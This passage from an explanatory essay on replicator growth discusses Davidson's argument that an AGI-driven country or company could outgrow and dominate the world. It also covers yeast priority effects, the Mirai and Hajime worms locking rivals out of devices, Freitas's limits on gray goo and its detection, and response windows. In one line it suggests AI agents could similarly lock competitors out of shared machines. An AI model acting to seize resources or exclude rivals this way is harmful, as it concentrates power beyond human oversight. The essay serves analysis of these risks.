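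*The monetary growth order* (2012) draws a parallel with sexual reproduction. Vito Volterra argued in 1938 that sexually reproducing populations cannot have an exponential basic growth rate, because males and females must first find each other. The 2012 paper compares this with increasing returns in economics, where whatever is already common tends to spread further.

Sakref and Rivoire noted in 2023 that no experiment had yet shown molecules multiplying faster than exponentially. Simulations by Kamimura and Kaneko suggest that such growth may easily disappear. They placed two kinds of molecule that help each other copy on a grid where each square holds one molecule. Growth was faster than exponential when copying was slow, but when copying was fast, the molecules crowded together, those in the middle had no room for copies, and growth became slower than exponential. Growth was exponential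 only when one of the two kinds copied and decayed much more slowly than the other. The exponent therefore depends on the surroundings as well as on the replicator.

### Could one economy outgrow all the others?

Tom Davidson applied faster-than-exponential growth to countries in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), an essay he presents as tentative. Economies have recently doubled about every 30 years. If both grew at the same exponential rate, an American economy eight times as large as Britain's would stay eight times as large. Davidson expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can automate physical as well as mental work. Output could then pay for more artificial workers, who would produce more output, and growth would keep accelerating. Davidson's graphs use the growth law with *p* equal to 2. If every country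 follows it with the same *k* and relies only on its own output, the largest eventually produces nearly all the world's output. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

The United States produces about 25% of world output, but if the countries producing the other 75% trade among themselves, they grow as one larger economy, and faster than the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could plausibly raise the US share to about 70%, by analogy with Britain's rise during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies already have more than half.

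A majority takes time to become overwhelming. Suppose a bloc has 60% of world output and its first doubling takes a year. Under the same growth law, its share reaches 67% at the end of that year, 75% six months later, and 90% a little less than two years from the start. By then its economy has grown to 16 times its original size, and the rest of the world's to almost three times.

No country makes everything it needs, so leaving world trade would be expensive. An isolated United States would have to rediscover what the chip-equipment maker ASML has learned before it could make more chips. Davidson imagines output falling to a third on all sides and argues that a leader might accept this, since an economy that soon doubles every year, or even every week, would recover quickly. The leader could also withdraw gradually, or threaten to leave to get better terms.

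Davidson finds the spread of technology a more convincing objection. Copying an invention is easier than making it, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the countries ahead of them. In effect, a country that copies has a higher *k* than the leader for as long as it is behind. Davidson expects a lot of copying by default. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States, so competing American AI companies would have strong reasons to help foreign manufacturers build robots and other new machines. Stopping this would take a large, coordinated government effort, perhaps by a group that had seized power or by an alliance trying to outgrow authoritarian states.

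A LessWrong commenter discussing *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* disputes this, arguing that once AI systems do all the sensitive work, there are no people left to leak secrets or be recruited as spies. The commenter concludes that even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the world as long as nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

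That condition covers most of what the economic argument omits. Forethought deliberately sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader, so the calculation describes what happens if everyone lets the leader go on growing. In the example above, the leader's share of world output rises by only seven percentage points in the first year, and its rivals still have a third. They would have time to see the trend and the means to act on it, and they could do serious damage even with a smaller economy.

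Another objection is that if 51 of 100 equal partners can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do it again, and people who foresee this may refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could prevent its own regions or companies from breaking away.

The essay also considers a single company, which Davidson thinks is less likely to succeed, though he doesn't rule it out. Suppose the company has a monopoly on the best AI and has acquired $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. Its capital must double nine times to overtake everyone else's. If it doubles every month, nine months of monopoly are enough. Davidson at first expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, which would mean nine years, but he later thought faster doubling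 more plausible.

Even a successful leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and the others could then catch up. To make its lead permanent, it would have to take resources while still ahead. Davidson's main example is solar energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches the Earth. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of the solar energy in space. How much it kept would depend on how well it could defend what it had taken.

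### When the first arrival keeps its place

Faster-than-exponential growth is only one way for an incumbent to become hard to dislodge. A replicator with ordinary exponential growth can do it by harming its rivals. The general Lotka–Volterra equations for two competitors include this effect:

d*N*₁/d*t* = *r*₁*N*₁(1 − (*N*₁ + *aN*₂)/*K*₁)

d*N*₂/d*t* = *r*₂*N*₂(1 − (*N*₂ + *bN*₁)/*K*₂)

The coefficient *a* measures how much one more member of population 2 holds back population 1, relative to the effect of one more member of population 1. The coefficient *b* measures the effect of population 1 on population 2 in the same way. If both coefficients are 1 and the ceilings are equal, these become the shared equations behind the earlier tables. A coefficient above 1 means that each rival holds a population back more than one of its own members does, for example by releasing a poison.

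Suppose population 2 arrived first and has reached its ceiling. A few newcomers of population 1 then grow at a rate of

*r*₁(1 − *aK*₂/*K*₁)

per head, which is negative if *a* is greater than *K*₁/*K*₂. Reversing the order of arrival gives the matching condition, that *b* is greater than *K*₂/*K*₁. If both conditions hold, neither population can invade the other, and the one that established itself first stays. With equal ceilings this means that *a* and *b* are both above 1, so each rival suppresses the other more than it suppresses itself.

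Growth rates do not appear in this condition. Once the incumbent is established, a newcomer gains nothing from being faster, because its growth rate multiplies a negative number. If *a* is 1.5 and the ceilings are equal, the newcomer's population halves in the time it would take to double twice if unchecked. Speed matters earlier, while both populations are small. If two rivals are equally fast and suppress each other equally, any head start eventually gives the leader the whole population. A lead of three doublings eventually produces a 100% share, rather than the 89% given by the equal-speed share formula.

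The first arrival can still lose if its rival's ceiling is high enough. With *a* and *b* both at 1.5, a population can invade regardless of who came first if its ceiling is more than one and a half times its rival's.

### Yeasts in nectar

Nectar is a good place to look for priority effects because it starts out sterile and pollinators bring in microbes at unpredictable times. In *Phylogenetic relatedness predicts priority effects in nectar yeast communities*, Peay, Belisle and Fukami (2012) tested six yeast species from the sticky monkeyflower, a Californian shrub, in small tubes of its nectar. They added about 200 cells of one species, waited two days, added another species and counted both three days later. They ran each of the 30 possible combinations of species and order five times.

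Yeasts that arrived early mostly grew as well as they did alone, while those that arrived late reached far lower numbers than they otherwise could. *Metschnikowia koreensis* and *M. reukaufii* each completely excluded the other when given the head start. Two other species grew poorly in nectar and could not exclude competitors even with a two-day head start. Even for a vigorous species, a head start did not always prevent invasion. *M. kunwiensis* reached more than 20,000 cells per microlitre, but another yeast still invaded.

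Priority effects were stronger between close relatives, which tended to need similar food. The two poor growers accounted for part of this pattern, but it remained when Peay and colleagues left them out. The design has another weakness as a test of the Lotka–Volterra condition, because an early yeast might win just by eating the food before its rival arrives.

Grainger, Letten and colleagues (2019), in *Applying modern coexistence theory to priority effects*, tested whether each of four nectar yeasts could grow when introduced into an established population of another, at two sugar levels and three acidity levels. In more than 90% of the 32 usable combinations, the yeasts suppressed each other more than themselves. In 13 of the 32, neither could invade the other, so the first arrival kept its place, which is called a priority effect. In the other 19, only one yeast could invade. Fewer than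 half of these classifications were statistically clear-cut. Adding large amounts of amino acids, the food that nectar yeasts run short of, reversed few of the priority effects, which suggests that something other than exhausted food caused them.

The four yeasts had a strict order of strength. A weaker yeast that arrived first could sometimes keep a stronger one out, but it could never invade where a stronger one was already established. A head start helped the weaker yeast only when the gap in strength was small enough. More sugar narrowed this gap and made priority effects more common. The experiment did not identify how the yeasts suppressed each other.

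The mechanism is clearer for yeast and bacteria. Chappell, Dhami and colleagues (2022), in *Wide-ranging consequences of priority effects governed by an overarching factor*, sampled 1,152 monkeyflowers at 12 sites along about 200 km of coast. Yeast or bacteria often dominated a flower, but both were abundant together less often than expected by chance. Neither distance between plants nor climate explained the pattern well. When the most common yeast and the most common bacterium were grown in artificial nectar, whichever arrived first strongly suppressed the other. The bacteria made the nectar more acidic, and acidic nectar slowed the yeast even when no bacteria were present.

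Arrival order can also determine whether a protective microbe works. The yeast *Aureobasidium pullulans* can protect wheat leaves against the fungus *Fusarium graminearum*. *Yeast–Fusarium interactions and mycotoxin modulation in the phyllosphere* reports that when researchers applied the yeast 24 or 48 hours before the fungus, infections were mild and the yeast grew as well as it did alone. When the fungus came first, lesions were larger and the yeast reached only 100 to 3,000 cells on a patch of leaf instead of 50,000 to 100,000.

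### How an early occupant loses its place

A much stronger competitor can take over directly, as in the 19 cases where one yeast could invade another. An incumbent may also lose its advantage when conditions change. Tucker and Fukami (2014), in *Environmental variability counteracts priority effects to facilitate species coexistence*, grew nectar yeast and bacteria at constant and varying temperatures. When temperatures varied, the order of arrival mattered less and the two could coexist. A review, *The Role of Phenotypic Plasticity and Within‐Environment Trait Variability*, suggests that this was because the yeast and the bacteria adjusted their growth differently to the changes.

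Newcomers can also evolve. Chappell and colleagues repeatedly moved yeast into fresh artificial nectar to imitate hummingbirds carrying it between flowers. Yeast constantly exposed to acidity like that created by the bacteria quickly became better at resisting it. The acid-tolerant yeast grew more slowly in neutral nectar, which suggests a trade-off. A method of suppression that works against a rival may therefore fail against its descendants, at least where the two meet often enough for the benefit of resistance to outweigh the slower growth.

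### Mirai and Hajime

A program that takes over a computer can lock out its competitors almost completely, and AI agents competing for a shared machine could do the same. Two worms that appeared in 2016, Mirai and Hajime, spread among home routers, cameras and other poorly protected devices. Mirai's operators used its botnet, or network of hijacked machines, to knock websites offline. Hajime launched no known attacks, and some observers suspected that its author wanted to protect the devices. Goldman (2017) reported in *Hajime Malware Infects Tens of Thousands of IoT Devices* that by April 2017 Hajime was increasingly competing with Mirai for these devices.

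Hajime closed four network ports as soon as it infected a device, blocking other worms from entering through them. The security company Symantec noted that Mirai was known to target some of these ports, and that Hajime left its author a back door. In Lotka–Volterra terms, the suppression was close to total, because one copy of Hajime on a device could keep out a rival no matter how many other machines that rival held.

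Hajime usually held each device only briefly. Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, tracked it for four months in 2018 by contacting its copies directly. The median copy lasted about five hours. For the first two months, about 40,000 copies were active at any time, but roughly 2,000 disappeared and 2,000 new ones appeared every 20 minutes.

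The most likely explanation is that restarting a device wiped the worm and reopened the ports it had closed, and the device was soon infected again. Herwig and colleagues could not confirm this from outside the devices. Earlier research had found that home routers restart less often in developed countries, yet copies of Hajime lasted less time in the United States than in Brazil or India, which is evidence against the explanation. If restarts were the main cause, the first worm to reach a device held it for only a few hours, and then the device went to whichever worm found it next. Over weeks, a worm that searched faster or from more machines would have the advantage.

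Mirai had been much larger, with 200,000 to 300,000 devices for much of 2016 and about 100,000 in 2017. It shrank while Hajime was spreading, but these totals do not measure how many devices Hajime took from Mirai or kept it from infecting.

Hajime grew fastest when it gained access to devices it had previously been unable to enter. On 24 March 2018 its controller released an update that let it enter another type of router. Most copies fetched the update around midnight, and the average number of active copies rose from about 43,000 in the last hour of that day to 71,000 in the first hour of the next. A day later it passed 93,000.

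## What slows a replicator: distance, materials and heat

The Hajime worm could reach a router on another continent in a fraction of a second, and the router already had everything the worm needed. A physical replicator has to travel to fresh supplies, find every element it is made of, and get rid of the heat released by building copies. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculated how much each of these requirements would slow the gray goo that Drexler had described. "Ecophagy" is Freitas's word for eating an ecosystem. The machines are hypothetical, but the limits on them come from ordinary physics and chemistry.

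### Two hours, if nothing interfered

Freitas started from a mechanical arm that Drexler had designed on paper. It would contain 4 million atoms and carry out about a million assembly steps per second. The smallest plausible machine would have two arms, a simple computer and other essentials, for a total of about 70 million atoms. Freitas estimated that it could copy itself in about 100 seconds, a tenth of the time given in Drexler's book. Quicker arms might reduce the copying time to one second, but Freitas thought this was probably unachievable because they would run too hot and fail too often.

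By his estimate, all living things together contain enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of machines. One machine weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, so the population would have to grow by a factor of about 7 × 10³². He used the formula

*M*(*t*) = *M*₀ e^(*t*/*τ*)

where *M* is the total mass of machines, *M*₀ is the starting mass and *τ* is the replication time. In this formula *τ* is an e-folding time, which means that the population grows by a factor of about 2.72 every 100 seconds instead of doubling. The doubling time is 69 seconds. Reaching the final mass takes 76 e-foldings, or 7,600 seconds, which Freitas rounds to 10⁴ seconds in his conclusions.

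Growth this fast requires each part of an unfinished machine to start working as soon as it is ready. If machines start copying only when they are complete, the population doubles every 100 seconds and needs 109 doublings, which take about three hours. Both versions, like Drexler's calculation, assume that food is always within reach.

### Distance and scarce elements

A machine too small to fly fast would travel mostly on the wind, at about 10 metres per second. Freitas estimated the time to cover the Earth as

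time = √(Earth's surface area / number of release sites) / speed

Travel from a single site would take about 26 days (his table gives 30), or about 300 times as long as unrestricted copying.

More release sites shorten the journey. The time falls to three days with 100 evenly spaced sites, six hours with 10,000 and 40 minutes with a million. At about 90,000 sites, travel takes no longer than the two hours of copying. Freitas concluded that distance alone cannot rule out conversion in 1,000 seconds or less. But somebody would have to put machines at all those sites, so distance is a much greater obstacle to an escape from one laboratory than to a planned release. Freitas thought it highly unlikely that machines able to eat every kind of living matter would arise purely by accident, because designing them would take a long, deliberate effort.

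Scarce elements also slow replication, because a replicator that needs a higher proportion of an element than its food contains has to process extra food to get it. Freitas compared the composition of three published designs for nanomachine parts with that of the human body and the Earth's crust. Sulphur was the scarcest element relative to need, making up 4 to 8% of the designs by weight but only 0.2% of the body, which would lengthen replication time by a factor of 19 to 41. At the upper figure, a replication time of 100 seconds would become more than an hour, and two hours for the whole biosphere would become three and a half days. A shortage of nitrogen could slow replication by a factor of up to 19, and a shortage of phosphorus by up to 13.

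These factors apply to particular designs. A designer who wanted fast replication would avoid scarce elements, and Freitas notes that one of the three designs was already more than 91% carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Scarcity constrains organisms more because their chemistry is less flexible. For example, a shortage of iron limits plankton growth in the open ocean.

### Waste heat

Freitas considered heat the more restrictive limit. The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and the amount it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. When the temperature is steady, the heat going out equals the sunlight absorbed plus any heat the machines produce. Choosing a maximum temperature therefore fixes how much heat the machines can give off per second, and so how quickly they can build. For the last doubling of the population,

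shortest time = heat released / (heat radiated at the chosen temperature − sunlight absorbed)

In this simplified model, which leaves out greenhouse gases, the Earth without machines has an average temperature of 8°C. At 12°C it can radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more. Freitas assumed, following Drexler, that the machines would release 100 megajoules per kilogram, or about 5 × 10²³ joules in the last doubling. Radiating that heat at the extra 10¹⁶ watts would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months. He put 4°C of warming near the threshold at which climate monitoring would immediately detect the machines. Faster machines would run hotter and be easier to notice.

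The result depends heavily on the temperature and the energy per kilogram, as these times from Freitas's calculations show:

| Average surface temperature | 100 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 100°C | 12 days | 1 day | 17 minutes |

A limit on heat also ends exponential growth. Once the machines reach it, they can add only a fixed mass per second, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. With a maximum of 27°C and 100 MJ/kg, they reach the limit when their total mass is only 0.001% of the mass of all living matter. The last 17 or so doublings take about seven months, and the final one takes half of that time. During those months, a machine that could copy itself in one second would have no advantage over one that needed 100 seconds. By the same reasoning, the 20 months for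 4°C of warming covers only the last doubling, and the whole heat-limited phase would last more than three years.

However, Freitas's times imply 100 megajoules of heat for every kilogram of living matter, but Drexler's figure was for each kilogram of finished product. Only about 23% of living matter would end up in machines, and half of those machines would already exist before the last doubling. Counting only the machines built in that doubling cuts the 20 months to about ten weeks, although breaking down the rest of the living matter would add some heat.

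Burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, which would warm the land and sea by only about 0.01°C if the heat spread evenly. Freitas argued that it would spread slowly, because the machines would be sitting on the leaves and wood they were eating, under a thin layer of still air, which insulates well. If all the heat stayed in the machines and their food, it would raise their temperature by some 5,000°C. He called his estimates of heat flow through the air crude and left the effects of wind and mixing for later study.

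Machines could reduce their heat output by working very slowly, but then the biosphere would have time to grow back. Freitas estimated that they would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of living matter each year to outpace regrowth.

Replicators that didn't use living matter for energy would also soon stop growing exponentially. Freitas also considered machines built from elements in ordinary rock and powered by sunlight. Even if they covered all the land from the start, they would need about 2.6 years to equal the mass of the biosphere. His solar-powered airborne machines would stop growing exponentially once they shaded one another.

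### How firm is the heat limit?

In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list message of 13 May, Finney (2000) welcomed Freitas's numbers but disputed his reassuring conclusion. Finney called the 20-month scenario absurd because it assumed that machines could consume most of the biosphere without climate monitors detecting them. He argued that people would notice the loss of New York long before they noticed four degrees of warming.

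Finney's more damaging criticism concerned the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram. Drexler had proposed it for systems in which saving energy was not a priority, but a replicator that has to stay cool would benefit from saving energy. Plants use about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, and Drexler thought 0.1 possible in theory. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, Freitas's seven months would shrink to about three weeks. Finney added that with Drexler's best design, replication could take minutes, perhaps as little as 76 seconds. The 76-second figure ignores heat and assumes a machine that copies itself in one second.

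Robert Bradbury, who had reviewed the paper before publication, replied the next day in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000). He agreed that people would notice the machines earlier and said the paper was meant to set outer limits. He argued that very efficient chemistry has to proceed slowly, in small and nearly reversible steps, and said he knew of no evidence that a machine could be both efficient and fast. He added that early nanotechnology would be less efficient than living things, which have had billions of years to improve.

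Slower copying would help less than this suggests. Suppose a machine used 10 megajoules per kilogram and took 10,000 seconds to replicate instead of 100. With a maximum temperature of 27°C, Freitas's formulas give a finishing time of still only about a month. Bradbury's trade-off would matter much more at 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, where heat alone would delay the machines by only a few hours.

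Finney also objected that Freitas had matched very advanced defenders against primitive attackers. The defenders could inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year, while the replicators were less efficient than grass. Bradbury answered that converting living matter into machines would change the light it reflects, so even efficient replicators would be hard to hide from equally advanced defenders. But he conceded that the paper did not separate early from mature nanotechnology and that its strategic analysis might have lacked detail. Freitas's calculation shows that heat can slow a replicator greatly. How much warning this would give depends on how much energy replication takes, which nobody can measure until such a machine exists.

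### Would anyone build such a machine?

By 2004 Drexler had changed his emphasis. He and Chris Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", which Drexler summarised in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004). They argued that useful products can be made without free-living replicators. A desktop factory with microscopic parts would be simpler and more efficient than a swarm and, like a printer, could not move on its own. So nobody would have a commercial reason to do the difficult engineering needed for a runaway replicator. Drexler called gray goo an "obsolete distraction", although he acknowledged that no physical law forbids it.

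The factories could still multiply. GiveWell's 2015 review, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, includes Drexler's estimate that such production systems could double their own capital in less than 10⁴ seconds, or under three hours. But people would control the factories' materials and power, and could cut off the supply.

The argument about incentives also does not apply to someone who wants to cause destruction. According to GiveWell, Phoenix thought that somebody would probably try to make gray goo eventually. But both he and Drexler thought other dangers, such as cheap mass production of weapons, were more likely and would probably come sooner.

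GiveWell found no scientific consensus on whether the underlying technology is possible. In a report, the US National Academy of Sciences found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such manufacturing. Freitas's results depend on all three. Britain's Royal Society said it had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible, although GiveWell thought this criticism might apply only to Drexler's earlier ideas.

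Laboratory work has since made progress on the basic step of putting atoms where a designer wants them. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026), Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, including Freitas and Merkle, placed carbon atoms two at a time on a silicon surface at 4 degrees above absolute zero. They used a microscope to press the surface against molecules that each carried one pair of atoms. Their largest pattern contained 18 carbon atoms, and success rates ranged from 84% to 97% depending on the kind of step. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), Blue, Morin and colleagues at the same company, CBN Nano Technologies, removed silicon atoms with a specially designed molecule. This worked in all 163 attempts, and they made structures by removing about ten atoms in sequence.

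Automation may speed up such work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that moves individual molecules to build materials with atomic precision.

Laboratory results still fall far short of Freitas's smallest machine, which has 70 million atoms and assembles them at a million steps per second. At the 93% success rate that Cowie and colleagues achieved for a single carbon pair, fewer than one in a thousand sequences of 100 steps would finish without an error. Their equipment also needs a supply of prepared molecules and does not copy itself.

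### Growth at a moving edge

Even with plenty of food and no heat problem, a population that spreads across a surface soon stops growing exponentially. Copies in the middle have neighbours on every side, and only those at the edge can reach anything new. Freitas and Merkle give an example of square factories that fill a surface side by side. After the first few copying cycles, their number after *n* cycles is

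2*n*² − 6*n* + 8

This matches ordinary doubling up to the fourth cycle, when there are 16 factories. By the twentieth cycle there are 688, whereas doubling would have produced about a million. In three dimensions, growth at the edge follows the cube of time instead of the square. Starting at many well-separated places delays the slowdown, as it does in Freitas's calculation of travel time.

The standard model of a spreading population adds random movement to the logistic equation:

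∂*N*/∂*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*) + *D* ∂²*N*/∂*x*²

Here *N* and *K* are densities at position *x* instead of totals, and *D* is the dispersal coefficient, which measures how quickly random movement spreads the copies out. (In the earlier tie condition, *D* stood for a number of doublings.) Far ahead of the front the population is sparse, so the bracket is close to 1. If the density there falls off as e^(−*a*(*x* − *ct*)), where *a* is the steepness of the decline and *c* is the speed of the front, substituting this into the equation gives

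*c* = *r*/*a* + *Da*

The lowest possible speed occurs when *a* is √(*r*/*D*), and it is

*c* = 2√(*rD*)

A population that starts in a limited area eventually spreads at close to this speed. *Stacked invasion waves in a competition-diffusion model with three species* (2019) uses the same formula for the speed of the fastest of three competing species.

Copying speed therefore matters less at a front than in a well-mixed resource. Halving the doubling time makes the front only 41% faster. A replicator that grows four times as fast as its rival but has a quarter of its dispersal coefficient advances at the same speed. The formula also sets no maximum speed, so it fails for very rapid replicators like Freitas's, which could advance no faster than the wind carried them.

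If a replicator's front advances at speed *c*, a head start *h* puts it a distance *ch* further out. Suppose two identical replicators start at opposite ends of a strip that a single front would take 100 hours to cross, and one starts three hours early. When the fronts meet, the leader holds 51.5% of the strip. If the two instead doubled every hour in a well-mixed resource, the same head start would give the leader 89% of the resource.

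On an open plane, the leader's relative advantage shrinks with time. Ten hours after the second replicator starts, the leader's circle has 69% more area, but after 100 hours it has only 6% more. But if both start in the same place, the second replicator starts behind the leader's front and has no free ground to take.

When one competitor is faster and the other is stronger, the outcome depends on how much open ground remains. Girardin and Lam (2018), in *Invasion of open space by two competitors*, proved that a weaker species can survive by spreading faster and reaching empty territory first. *Sharp estimates for the spreading speed of the Lotka-Volterra diffusion system* (2019) describes an earlier proof that the weaker species can survive this way even if the stronger one dominates the ground where both begin. The faster species takes the open space, and then one of the two replaces the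 other at a lower speed.

The leading species can also delay the one behind it. *Spreading dynamics for diffusive competition systems in shifting environments* (2026) finds that a fast but weaker competitor should slow the advance of a stronger one in a habitat that moves with the climate. These results assume unlimited space. On a finite planet, the weaker species could stay ahead only until it ran out of new territory.

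If newcomers cannot displace residents, they must wait for places to become free, as many plants do. In *Fisher Waves and the Velocity of Front Propagation*, a better competitor spreads through an occupied area only if it starts as a cluster larger than a critical radius. A few scattered newcomers can therefore fail even though they reproduce faster than the residents.

### Races across space

Space colonisation is an extreme case of growth at a moving edge. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists who land at a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards other stars. Whoever reaches an empty star first keeps it. If colonists vary in their behaviour, those at the edge will eventually be the ones who sustain the highest average speed, counting both flights and stops.

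As a result, each colony at the edge may launch a huge number of seeds, but on average only one survives to found a new colony. If more survived, some colonists could pull ahead by accepting heavier losses in exchange for more speed. Competition therefore leads colonists to trade growth in numbers for speed. Hanson added in a 1998 mailing-list message, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, that the resources needed to catch colonists who slip ahead grow roughly exponentially with their lead. So although a head start gains territory only in proportion to time, it may be extremely hard to reverse.

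In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) propose launching probes directly to other galaxies instead of advancing slowly from star to star. Each probe would carry a 30-gram replicator that builds what it needs after landing. The probes would travel at 50%, 80% or 99% of the speed of light, depending on the rocket used for braking. They calculate that about six hours of the Sun's energy would be enough to start colonising the reachable universe, assuming technology that people might develop over the next few thousand years.

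The expansion of the universe makes speed more valuable, because it carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. A forum summary, *what are the claims arguments made in eternity in six hours*, lists 116 million reachable galaxies at 50% of light speed and 4.13 billion at 99%. Nearly doubling the speed gives access to about 36 times as many galaxies.

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, worked out when it pays to wait for a faster ship. A ship that leaves later by a time *h* arrives first at a distance *L* if

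*L*(1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂) > *h*

where *v*₁ is the earlier ship's speed and *v*₂ the later one's. This has the same form as the tie condition for growing populations, with distance in place of the number of doublings and travel time per unit of distance in place of doubling time. Over a billion light years, a gain of about one part in a billion in speed is worth a year's delay for ships travelling near the speed of light.

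A replicator can gain that extra speed by growing at home first. In Sandberg's example, one group has 80% of a solar system's resources and sends a ship 200 light years at 83% of light speed, arriving after 240 years. Its rival can reach only 55% of light speed and would take 361 years. But if the rival first collects resources from nearby stars, it can launch a much faster ship and arrive after 214 years. To win, it must spend between seven and 40 years collecting.

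Sandberg assumes that nobody can seize a claimed star, because its owners could destroy the resources before giving them up. He also assumes that the first group neglects the nearby stars, which he calls a major strategic mistake. If it took those stars first, it would keep its advantage. A head start becomes permanent when it lets one group settle galaxies that the other can no longer reach at any speed.

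## How much time lies between detection and irreversible loss

Anything that slows a replicator gives people more time to stop it, but they can use that time only once they have noticed it.

### The response window

In a time *t*, a population multiplies by 2^(*t*/*T*). Starting from the detection threshold, it reaches the point of irreversible loss when this factor equals the ratio of the two population sizes. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives the response window:

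*W* = *T* log₂(population at irreversible loss / population at detection)

People cannot spend the whole window fighting the replicator. They first have to confirm that the alarm is real, decide what to do and get countermeasures working, so

time to spare = *W* − (time to confirm + time to decide + time to deploy)

If the result is negative, the response comes too late.

Suppose monitoring picks up a replicator at 1,000 copies and the loss becomes permanent at a million. The population doubles ten times in between. If confirming, deciding and deploying take 12 hours altogether, the outcome depends almost entirely on the doubling time:

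| Doubling time | Response window | With a detector ten times as sensitive | With half the growth rate | Time to spare in the original window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 minutes | 13 minutes | 20 minutes | None |
| 1 hour | 10 hours | 13 hours | 20 hours | None (2 hours too late) |
| 3 days | 30 days | 40 days | 60 days | 29 days |

A detector ten times as sensitive always adds log₂ 10, or 3.3, doubling times. Halving the growth rate doubles the window. In this example, that adds as much time as making the detector a thousand times as sensitive, which would mean detecting the first copy. But slowing growth helps only once it takes effect, so if people manage it after five of the ten doublings, they have 15 hours instead of 20 with the hourly replicator.

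Shortening the delay by one doubling time helps as much as doubling the detector's sensitivity. Against the hourly replicator, a shorter delay or a more sensitive detector could be enough when the response would otherwise arrive two hours late. Neither would help against the one-minute replicator, which grows from one copy to a million in 20 minutes. Only a defence that is already in place and acts automatically could stop it.

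The formula assumes that growth stays exponential until the loss. If growth is logistic instead, the time between detection and irreversible loss is longer by one doubling time when loss becomes permanent at half the ceiling, and by 3.3 doubling times when it becomes permanent at 90%.

### Two days of growth and three and a half hours of warning

The airborne machines that Freitas considered are a good test of the formula. They would float as dust, take carbon and hydrogen from carbon dioxide and water vapour, and run on sunlight. Freitas thought building a replicator almost entirely from elements in the air would be very difficult but theoretically possible.

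Smaller machines would copy themselves faster, because they have more surface area for their mass to collect gas and light, but ultraviolet light would destroy them sooner. Freitas therefore gave each one a thick graphite shield, which brought its radius to 275 nanometres. He estimated an e-folding time of 2,750 seconds, or a doubling time of about 32 minutes.

He defined full opacity as the point at which the machines' combined cross-section equals the surface area of the Earth. The time to reach a fraction *f* of it from a single machine is

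time = 2,750 seconds × ln(4*fR*²/*r*²)

where *R* is the Earth's radius and *r* is the machine's. Full opacity takes about 2 × 10²⁷ machines, or 91 doublings, and comes after 2.0 days. Freitas assumed that instruments could detect a 1% change in sunlight, which happens after 1.85 days. By then 84 of the 91 doublings are over. The response window is 32 minutes times log₂ 100, or about 3.5 hours.

A particle monitor could give an earlier warning. Freitas noted that the monitors in computer-chip factories already measured about ten particles per cubic metre, and suggested that more discriminating ones might detect the machines at less than a hundred-millionth of full opacity. At a hundred-millionth, 27 doublings remain and the window is 14 hours. A millionfold gain in sensitivity makes the window only four times as long. The original instruments would give the same 14 hours if the machines copied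 themselves a quarter as fast.

The monitor would also have to distinguish the machines from ordinary dust. At a hundred-millionth of full opacity, each cubic metre of air would contain about five machines, among some 20 million natural particles in the quiet countryside or 150 million in the worst city centres. Most natural particles are much smaller than the machines, so a monitor could exclude them by size, but outdoor air also contains hundreds of bacteria and fungal spores per cubic metre.

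Two assumptions in the example make the danger look more sudden than it might be. It assumes that the machines are spread evenly from the start, but the wind would take almost a month to carry them around the world from a single release site, and the sky would darken in some places long before others. It also treats full opacity as the point of irreversible loss, but if the machines were scattered at random, about 37% of direct sunlight would still get through at that point. The machines would then shade one another, so they would add only a fixed mass per second and would need another 72 days to use up the remaining carbon in the air. Freitas estimated that defensive machines trailing fine nets could sweep the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours. That is too slow to prevent full opacity after a warning at 1%, but might be fast enough to save most plants.

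### Where the formula misleads

The formula depends on how many replicators exist at one moment, but in many monitoring systems the chance of detection accumulates over time. *The nexus between disease surveillance, adaptive human behavior and epidemic containment* (2025) models daily tests of randomly chosen people and counts an outbreak as detected once there is a 95% probability that at least one test has found an infected person. This happens when the expected total number of positive tests reaches about three.

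With 1,000 tests a day and an infection that doubles every three days, testers reach this level when about 0.06% of people are infected. If the infection doubles every six days, the figure falls to about 0.03%, because testers have more days to find it while it is rare. If the loss becomes permanent when 10% of people are infected, halving the growth rate extends the window from 22 days to 50, because testers find the infection when fewer people have it and it then spreads more slowly.

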